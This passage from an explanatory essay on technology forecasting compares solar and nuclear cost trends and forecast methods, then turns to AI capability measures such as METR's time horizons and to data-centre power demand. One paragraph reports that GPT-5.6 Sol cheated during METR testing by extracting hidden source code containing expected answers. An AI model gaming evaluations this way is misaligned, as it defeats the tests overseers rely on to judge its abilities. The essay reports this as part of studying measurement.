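| Amount used worldwide in 2024 | about 2,100 billion kWh | about 2,700 billion kWh |
| Cost per unit | modules: down about 12% a year since 1956 | French plants: up 1% to 3% a year, late 1970s to about 2000 |

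Solar capacity is five times nuclear capacity but still produces less electricity, because panels produce nothing at night and reactors run most of the time. Comparing the two by price per watt of capacity therefore makes solar look cheaper than it is. A grid that relies heavily on solar power also needs storage, and module prices don't include that cost.

More recent reactors have not reversed the trend. The two newest in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and opened seven years late. France's Flamanville 3 cost about four times its original budget and was 12 years late.

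### Why the costs diverged

A typical panel produces about 500 watts in full sun, and a large reactor produces more than a billion. Solar factories now make around a billion panels a year, while the world has built fewer than a thousand power reactors. A panel maker can change a production step and see the result within weeks, but a reactor builder may wait ten years to find out whether a new design is cheaper, and by then many of the engineers have left.

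But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because France built 58 reactors in its main programme, almost six doublings of cumulative production. If each doubling had cut costs by 20%, a common figure for manufactured goods, the last reactors would have cost about a quarter as much as the first. Kleidon and colleagues attribute the rise in nuclear costs partly to stricter safety requirements, and the fall in solar costs to a much simpler technology. The French also kept moving to larger reactors, so builders had less chance to reuse what they had learned.

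Another explanation is that workers assemble most of a nuclear plant on site, where conditions vary, while panels come from factories. But crews also install solar plants and wind farms on site, and the balance-of-system cost of solar plants fell by about 12% a year, while that of wind farms has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that panels stayed about the same size, so installers could standardise their work, whereas turbines kept growing and became harder to put up. On this evidence, site work can become cheaper if the parts are small and don't change much, but a reactor's parts are large and change a lot.

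Regulation raised American costs, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when builders had to modify plants that were already under construction. Costs also rose in France, where one state-owned utility built standard designs with strong government support, so regulation and lawsuits like those in America are less likely to explain the increase there. Some of the extra spending made plants safer, so a newer reactor is a somewhat different product from an older one.

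South Korea is the most likely exception. In 2016, Jessica Lovering and her co-authors collected construction costs for more than half of the world's reactors. In their data, Korean costs fell by roughly half between the early 1970s and the late 2000s, or about 2% a year. The country built a dozen reactors of very similar design, often several at one site, and its state-owned industry kept building without long gaps.

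Koomey, Grübler and a co-author criticised that study for selective use of data and for using "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. At 7% a year, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a five-year project and 45% to that of a ten-year one. The objection to overnight costs is weaker for the Korean reactors that finished quickly, because including interest would make them look even better against slower projects elsewhere. It is stronger for recent Korean reactors such as Shin Hanul 1, which was under construction from 2012 to 2022.

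The Korean figures also come from the industry itself, so outsiders can't easily check them. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from weak quality control. If the figures are right, nuclear costs don't have to rise, but South Korea's fell by only 2% a year, about a sixth of the rate for solar modules.

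China, which people often credit with cheap solar power, probably explains most of the fall in solar costs since 2006 but not the earlier decline. Costs had already fallen about 1,000-fold by 2005, before Chinese factories were important. Baumgärtner and Farmer divide China's contribution, roughly a fivefold reduction, by the total reduction of 10,000-fold, and conclude that it accounts for only 0.05% of the decline. This understates China's share, because cost reductions multiply instead of adding up. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of five is about 17% of a factor of 10,000, and about 70% of the tenfold fall since 2006.

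### Is fast improvement limited to information technology?

Solar modules improved several times faster than the 1.5% to 3% a year that IEEE Spectrum found for most technologies outside electronics. Most of the savings came from cheaper silicon, thinner cells, larger factories and better efficiency. Computer chips are also made of silicon, but they improved mainly because engineers shrank their transistors. Shrinking doesn't help a solar panel, because a smaller panel catches less sunlight.

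Other products in Farmer and Lafond's data that have no connection with electronics also improved quickly for a time. The cost of polyester fibre fell by about 11% a year and that of acrylic fibre by about 10%, each over a little more than a decade. Most of the fastest rates were still in information technology, where transistors became about 39% cheaper a year, and improvement at that pace is rare in other fields. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster, by 57% a year, though sequencing depends heavily on computers.

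### A forecast with a known error

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong a simple cost forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. The shocks add up, so a bad year raises all later costs, and costs do not have to return to a fixed trend line.

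To make a forecast, one starts from the latest cost and extends it at the average past rate. If the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The second comes from estimating the drift from a limited record. A mistake in the drift adds to the forecast error every year, so its squared effect grows with τ², but a longer record makes the mistake smaller.

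Suppose a product costs $100, its cost has been falling at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and K is 0.10. The table gives the middle forecast and the range that should contain the actual cost 95% of the time.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Range with 5 past changes | Range with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $33 to $113 | $37 to $99 |
| 20 | $14 | $1.90 to $96 | $3.90 to $47 |

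With 20 past changes, the 20-year forecast error is 0.10 × √(20 + 400/20), or 0.63. With only five, it is 1.00. Even with an infinitely long record, future shocks would cause an error of 0.45.

These ranges are somewhat too narrow for real use. They assume that K is known, but a forecaster must estimate it from the same short record. Real shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond found that allowing for this carryover roughly doubles the squared error, which makes the typical error about 40% larger.

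### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts for a past date made using only the data available then. They took six years of costs for a technology, forecast the cost in each later year for up to 20 years, then moved the starting date forward and repeated the process. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to milk and beer.

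Individual records were too short to test the formula, so the test pooled forecast errors across technologies, after dividing each error by its technology's volatility. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, and were smaller when the records were longer. At long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

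They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year has a K of about 0.10, and one whose cost falls at 50% has a K of about 0.40. A forecast for a technology like chips therefore needs a much wider range than one for a technology like milk.

The main weakness is how they chose the 53 technologies. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear electricity would be one of the 13. The forecast errors they measured therefore apply only to technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster also risks picking one that doesn't. Many of the remaining series are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972,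 so those series largely cover one industry's postwar boom.

### The solar forecast and what happened next

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Their middle forecast was $0.30 a watt in 2023 and $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. They gave modules a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The 2023 cost of $0.26 is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, so costs fell slightly faster than the middle forecast. Prices then dropped sharply. In 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, below the middle forecast for 2030. Many of the factories were losing money because the industry had built too much capacity, so some of that drop may reverse.

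The forecast did well, but the test wasn't very demanding. With the correction for shocks that carry over, the 95% range for 2023 ran from about 7 cents to $1.26, so even a price 50% higher than in 2013 would have fallen within it. The middle forecast is more impressive, because it was for continued rapid decline when many energy models projected much less.

The method can also compare two technologies. If a competitor costs a third as much as solar modules and doesn't improve, modules whose cost falls 10% a year should catch up after ln 3 / 0.10, or 11 years. Because random shocks also affect costs, the chance that modules are cheaper in year 11 is about 50%.

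### Time or cumulative production

Lafond and colleagues ran similar hindcasts on 51 of the 53 technologies to compare Moore's law, which extends a cost trend over time, with Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. The Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures, which no real forecaster has. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

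The two laws agree when cumulative production grows steadily, which it usually does even if yearly production is erratic. According to a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues, if yearly production grows at about 10% a year and that rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points.

The cost of solar modules fell by 23% for each doubling of cumulative production, which grew at a continuous rate of 31.8% a year. Under Wright's law, those figures imply a yearly cost decline of 12.09%, close to the 12.13% given by the time trend.

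The choice matters more for governments, because they can lower costs by buying more panels if Wright's law holds, but can only wait if Moore's law does. The hindcasts can't show which law is right, since lower costs also lead people to buy more. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite research on the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to their price. It suggests that higher demand did lower costs, but that a simple time trend predicted them about as well.

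*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses Wright's law to forecast costs, with error ranges, for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. In forecasts made as if from earlier dates, most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% range. The electrolyser forecasts did worse because the cost record was short and erratic.

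They then compared these results with integrated assessment models, which represent energy, the economy and the climate together and inform international climate reports. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the ten years it fell by about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

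### Forecasts of how much solar power the world would build

The International Energy Agency also underestimated how much solar capacity the world would build. Its 2010 solar roadmap had solar panels supplying 11% of the world's electricity in 2050. In 2014 it raised this to 16%, in a scenario that assumed strong support for renewable energy. Farmer and Lafond instead extrapolated the trend of the previous three decades, when solar output grew by 42.5% a year. At that pace, solar would provide 20% of the world's total energy by 2027.

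*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) gives a more extreme, though unofficial, example of early saturation. Using data up to 2017, it forecast that renewables other than hydropower would supply just 2.1% of the world's energy in 2030, the equivalent of 317 million tonnes of oil, and 5.4% in 2050. Modis's simulations also gave Grübler his rule for estimating ceilings.

| Projection | Expected | Outcome (approximate) |
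|---|---|---|
| Agency roadmap, 2010 | about 200 gigawatts of solar in 2020 | more than 700 gigawatts |
| Agency roadmap, 2010 | about 900 gigawatts in 2030 | passed by 2022 |
| Agency's high-renewables scenario, 2014 | about 1,700 gigawatts in 2030 | passed in 2024 |
| Extrapolation of past growth, 2015 | output multiplied by about 35 in the ten years from 2014 | multiplied by about 11 |
| Logistic forecast, data to 2017 | 317 million tonnes of oil equivalent from renewables in 2030 | about 400 million from wind and solar alone in 2024 |

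After ten years, the official roadmap was too low by a factor of more than three, and the extrapolation was too high by about the same factor. Solar output grew by about 27% a year in the decade after 2014, very fast but well below its earlier pace. The agency and the climate modellers called their figures scenarios instead of forecasts, but many governments and companies used them as forecasts because they needed something to plan around.

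Modellers of solar power assumed a slowdown for which the data gave little evidence, whereas utilities in the 1970s extended a growth rate that was about to collapse. Way and colleagues explain that many models limited how fast solar capacity could grow and how cheap it could become. Without such limits, a model that always picks the cheapest option might build only solar plants. The limits were there partly to prevent that result, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimum.

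Logistic growth barely slows while a technology is far below its ceiling, so an early slowdown was a poor default assumption for solar power. In 2014 solar supplied about 0.2% of the world's energy. Even if its ceiling were as low as 10%, a logistic curve would have put its growth rate only about 2% below the initial rate. American households, by contrast, already had most of the main appliances by 1973. In both cases, a forecaster would have learned more by asking how much of the market was left than by looking at the growth rate alone.

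Some climate scenarios still use old assumptions about solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer examined about 570 scenarios from 13 models in a database used for United Nations climate reports. Several project less solar capacity in 2040 than operates today, and about 85% project higher solar costs than Baumgärtner and Farmer's middle forecast. Updating the starting prices removes much of the cost gap.

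### Breaks in trend and cost floors

A method that extrapolates from past data can't predict a break in trend. In the mid-2000s, a shortage of purified silicon stopped the fall in solar module prices for several years. A forecaster who used only those years would have expected flat prices, but prices fell by about four fifths between 2008 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges allow only for breaks no larger than those in their data. Farmer and Lafond also note that a 1980 forecast of nuclear output based on past growth would have been far too high.

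A floor is easier to miss, because a total cost can keep falling while one part of it stays fixed. Suppose the turbine and the rest of a wind farm each cost $500 per kilowatt, and only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year, but after 30 years it is $647 per kilowatt and falling by only 0.9% a year. Extending the initial 2% decline over those 30 years would have given $545.

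Baumgärtner and Farmer find this pattern in actual wind costs. They expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35. Way and colleagues had rejected cost floors because they knew of no evidence for them. Unlike the floors in the older models, the wind floor comes from measuring the parts separately. It would disappear, though, if builders found a cheaper way to install turbines.

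Solar electricity has no such floor in the data. Baumgärtner and Farmer's middle forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs keep falling with time. But at current growth rates, solar and wind power would meet all of the world's useful energy demand by around 2036, so construction has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower construction means slower cost declines, and the middle forecast for 2050 rises to between $12 and $15.

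Physics also limits how much efficiency can lower costs. An ordinary silicon cell can't convert more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial panels already convert more than 22%. Higher efficiency can therefore cut the cost per watt by only about another quarter unless manufacturers switch to a different kind of cell. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper glass, frames, land and labour, and we can't predict how cheap those will get from a trend in module prices.

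## AI capability: different rates on different tasks, and the dispute over the shape of the curve

AI capability has no natural unit comparable to a solar panel's cost per watt. The measure forecasters cite most is the length of the tasks a model can complete. By that measure, the best models have improved between 3.6-fold and 17-fold a year, depending on the period, which is faster than any technology in the earlier sections. The same models have improved much more slowly on some other tasks, and researchers disagree about how long the fast growth will last.

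### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a curve for its chance of success, p:

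p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The formula is a logistic curve, but it describes how success varies with task length, so it implies nothing about how horizons will grow over the years.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about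 a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The professionals are skilled but new to the project, so someone who already knows the code would often be much faster.

### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The table uses the new set.

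| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first five figures date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. At this pace of growth, 20% is about a month of progress.

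| Models released | Doubling time | Horizon multiplied each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |

The choice of tasks greatly affects these rates. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which is 10-fold growth a year instead of 17-fold. A doubling time of four months, which many people now quote, gives 8-fold growth.

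METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

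Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time could also be biased if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and the reanalysis could not test for this.

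In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

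### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. A single benchmark is of limited use for tracking progress because no score can exceed 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by giving each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

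score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these numbers together. It can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both, and it can replace benchmarks that have become too easy with harder ones.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so only the number of points gained is meaningful, and a rise from 150 to 165 is not 10% growth. In September 2026 Epoch estimated the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

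Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

People can look at the same models and disagree about the shape of AI progress because the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line while the time horizon has risen exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If he is right, there is no answer to whether AI capability in general grows exponentially, only to whether a particular measure does.

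Models that are better at one kind of task are usually, but not always, better at the others, so a single number also leaves out some differences between them. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest overall score, 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch uses only mathematics benchmarks, Astra scores 170, a record. When it uses only software benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The size of Astra's lead therefore depends on how many mathematics and software benchmarks Epoch includes.

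The newest evidence of a change in pace comes from Anthropic's own version of the index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The result is hard for outsiders to check because it relies on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement on the blog thezvi, says that on public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate.

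### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examined whether the trend METR had found for software also held for other work, using published scores from nine benchmarks instead of running new tests. Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, it estimated h and β as before. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

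On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, β is much higher than 0.6, and the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
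| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Computer use was far behind but was not improving more slowly. Its horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, which is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a lag of about two years at four months per doubling. Poor tools may have been one reason for the lag, since the OSWorld paper found that three quarters of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

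AI improved more slowly at driving than at the other tasks. Its driving horizon doubled every 20 months, which is growth of about 52% a year, while its horizon on mathematics contest problems doubled in about three months, or 16-fold a year. The ratio between the two therefore grew more than tenfold in a year. Driving still improved faster than transistor density, which has grown 41% a year over the long run, although distance or time between driving failures is not really comparable with transistors per square millimetre.

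METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But the method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and METR left out benchmarks where they weren't. In one test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video needn't be a long task.

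### The slow tasks since 2025

Computer use has kept improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier. These are OpenAI's own figures. The minutes measure the model's time, not a person's, so they can't be converted into a time horizon. The results fit METR's picture of computer use as a domain that started late but is improving quickly.

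There is less evidence for driving. In the summer of 2026, METR's tracker still relied on the 2025 study for domains outside software, so it has no newer data to confirm or correct the study's estimate of 20 months.

Models also improve slowly when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. When the same kind of model may reason in writing, it can have a horizon of hours that doubles every few months.

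Judgment is the other weak area. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are behind, but it would take more than one round of tests to tell whether they are catching up.

### Why benchmarks favour fast-improving tasks

Benchmark builders need tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score. AI companies can use the same kinds of tasks to train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so models improve most on the work that is easiest to test. METR adds that researchers may choose subjects where they expect progress soon. A test on which every model scores zero also shows no trend. Farmer and Lafond introduced a similar bias into their cost data by dropping the technologies that had not improved.

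METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some that METR itself acknowledges: a computer scores the answers, the model doesn't deal with other agents, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The benchmarks also leave out most of management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

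AI companies have recently produced better evidence on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can turn these figures into rough horizons, if one takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups.

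| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, grew only slightly more slowly on real research tasks than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew more slowly, at about the same rate as Tesla's self-driving. The two rates differ because success came to depend less on a task's length. Doubling the length cut the odds of success by half in March and by 37% in October. Agents therefore improved more on long tasks than on short ones, but the 80% horizon depends on how reliably they complete short tasks.

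The 80% figures are rough because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

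Success rates vary just as much by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Forecasts depend on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. If horizons on real work stay 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, they are five doublings behind, or about 20 months. If they grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. METR left this question open in 2025. In the OpenAI data, the factor appears nearly constant at 50% success and the gap appears to widen at 80%, but the data cover only seven months at one company.

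### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are just as compatible with a plateau as with exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR had found one far in the future.

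The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The logistic seems to fit much better by this measure, but squaring the errors gives most of the weight to the newest models. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that predicts a horizon of zero for GPT-4 therefore has a squared error of only 5.4², or 29, for that model, while one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% has a squared error of 17.3², or 299.

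The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, released within about a year. A logistic curve that matches them closely puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute, less than a fifth of the measured value. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for GPT-4 and GPT-5. This method makes more sense for testing exponential growth over six years, but it also gives old models a large influence on a forecast.

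Ge and colleagues also suggest why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's ability as the product of a base part, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and a reasoning part, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve. In their fit, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

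They prove a general version of this for k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time and α is the spacing. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. With three curves, the continuous growth rate starts near 3, falls to about 2 after the first curve flattens, then to about 1, and finally to zero. In computing, by contrast, each new technology replaced the last one instead of multiplying it.

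This simple version doesn't match the record very well, because its growth should slow each time a part flattens, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2019. The fitted model avoids this problem by counting reasoning only from when companies introduced it, so reasoning can speed growth up. The mechanism is plausible, but whether growth stops depends on whether anyone finds a third part, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to others.

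### The ceiling their curve implies

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4's was 109 minutes in July. The curve should have been between these values at the inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 190 to 220 minutes, or 3.1 to 3.6 hours.

Later models can't be compared directly with this ceiling because METR changed its tasks. Recent models tested on both sets had horizons 11% to 55% longer on the new tasks. Raising the top of the range by the full 55% gives a generous ceiling of 5.6 hours on the new tasks.

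| Model | Tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4.8 hours | 3.1 to 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | about 12 hours | at most 5.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | new | at least 16 hours | at most 5.6 hours |

METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart seven weeks before the paper's date, so the ceiling was already too low when the paper came out. That result alone was not decisive, because the 95% range for Opus 4.5 went down to 1.8 hours. The range for Opus 4.6 also starts slightly below the generous ceiling, at 5 hours. But the estimate for Mythos would have to be almost three times too high to fit under that ceiling, and the curve was too low for all three models, so the single logistic curve has almost certainly failed.

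The model with separate base and reasoning parts is harder to reject. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then flattens. METR's 196-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a time horizon of about 6 hours by that month. If the reasoning part was halfway to its ceiling in June, the plateau should be at roughly twice that, or 12 hours, and perhaps 18 or 19 hours on the new tasks. Time horizons reached such levels earlier than forecast, but METR can't measure horizons above 16 hours well enough to say that any AI model has passed this plateau.

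### What survives of the argument

Ge and colleagues argue that forecasts of exponential growth in AI are fragile, though they don't claim to have shown that AI will plateau. Part of their argument holds up. A close fit to past horizons is weak evidence about future ones, whether the curve is theirs or METR's. METR rejects logistic fits because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, and the air traffic forecasts failed for the same reason. This is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

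The exponential forecast was also too low. Extending METR's 196-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of about 3.4 hours for February 2026, less than a third of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some people expect growth faster than any exponential. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one contributor argues that the horizon could become infinite at a finite date, but concedes that the trend is noisy. The argument starts from β in METR's formula, which measures how strongly success depends on task length. If that dependence keeps weakening, a model that succeeds on more than half of short tasks will eventually do so at any length. OpenAI's figures do show it weakening, but the 80% horizon hardly moved over the same months, so a model could have an enormous 50% horizon and still be unreliable on short tasks.

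The paper's most useful idea is probably that progress has separate parts. What models can do without written reasoning has grown slowly, which supports the claim that reasoning has driven much of the recent gain. It gives less support to the claim that the base part has levelled off, because the time horizon without written reasoning has roughly doubled every year since 2019, though an average over seven years could hide a recent slowdown. A forecaster who accepts the division would look for signs that gains from reasoning are running out, which would appear in models released after mid-2026. METR's November update showed exponential growth continuing on tasks that a computer can check, which is early evidence that those gains had not yet run out.

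## AI data centres and the power grid: a fast technology that depends on a slow one

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, most of which draw power from grids that grow by a few percent a year. From 2019 to early 2025, the power demand of the largest AI clusters doubled about every year. AI has been able to grow so much faster than the grid because it still uses less than 1% of the world's electricity. If its electricity use doubled every year, that share would no longer be small within a few years. In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, developers already want far more power than the local grid can deliver.

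### Growth of clusters, data centres and total electricity use

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the power needs of leading AI clusters doubled each year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% range of 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold. The highest requirement rose from 13 megawatts in January 2019, for the US government's Summit, to about 300 megawatts in March 2025, for xAI's Colossus. Growth between those two machines works out at 66% a year. The paper's estimate comes from a line fitted to 57 systems that ranked in the top ten when they opened, so it depends less on any single system.

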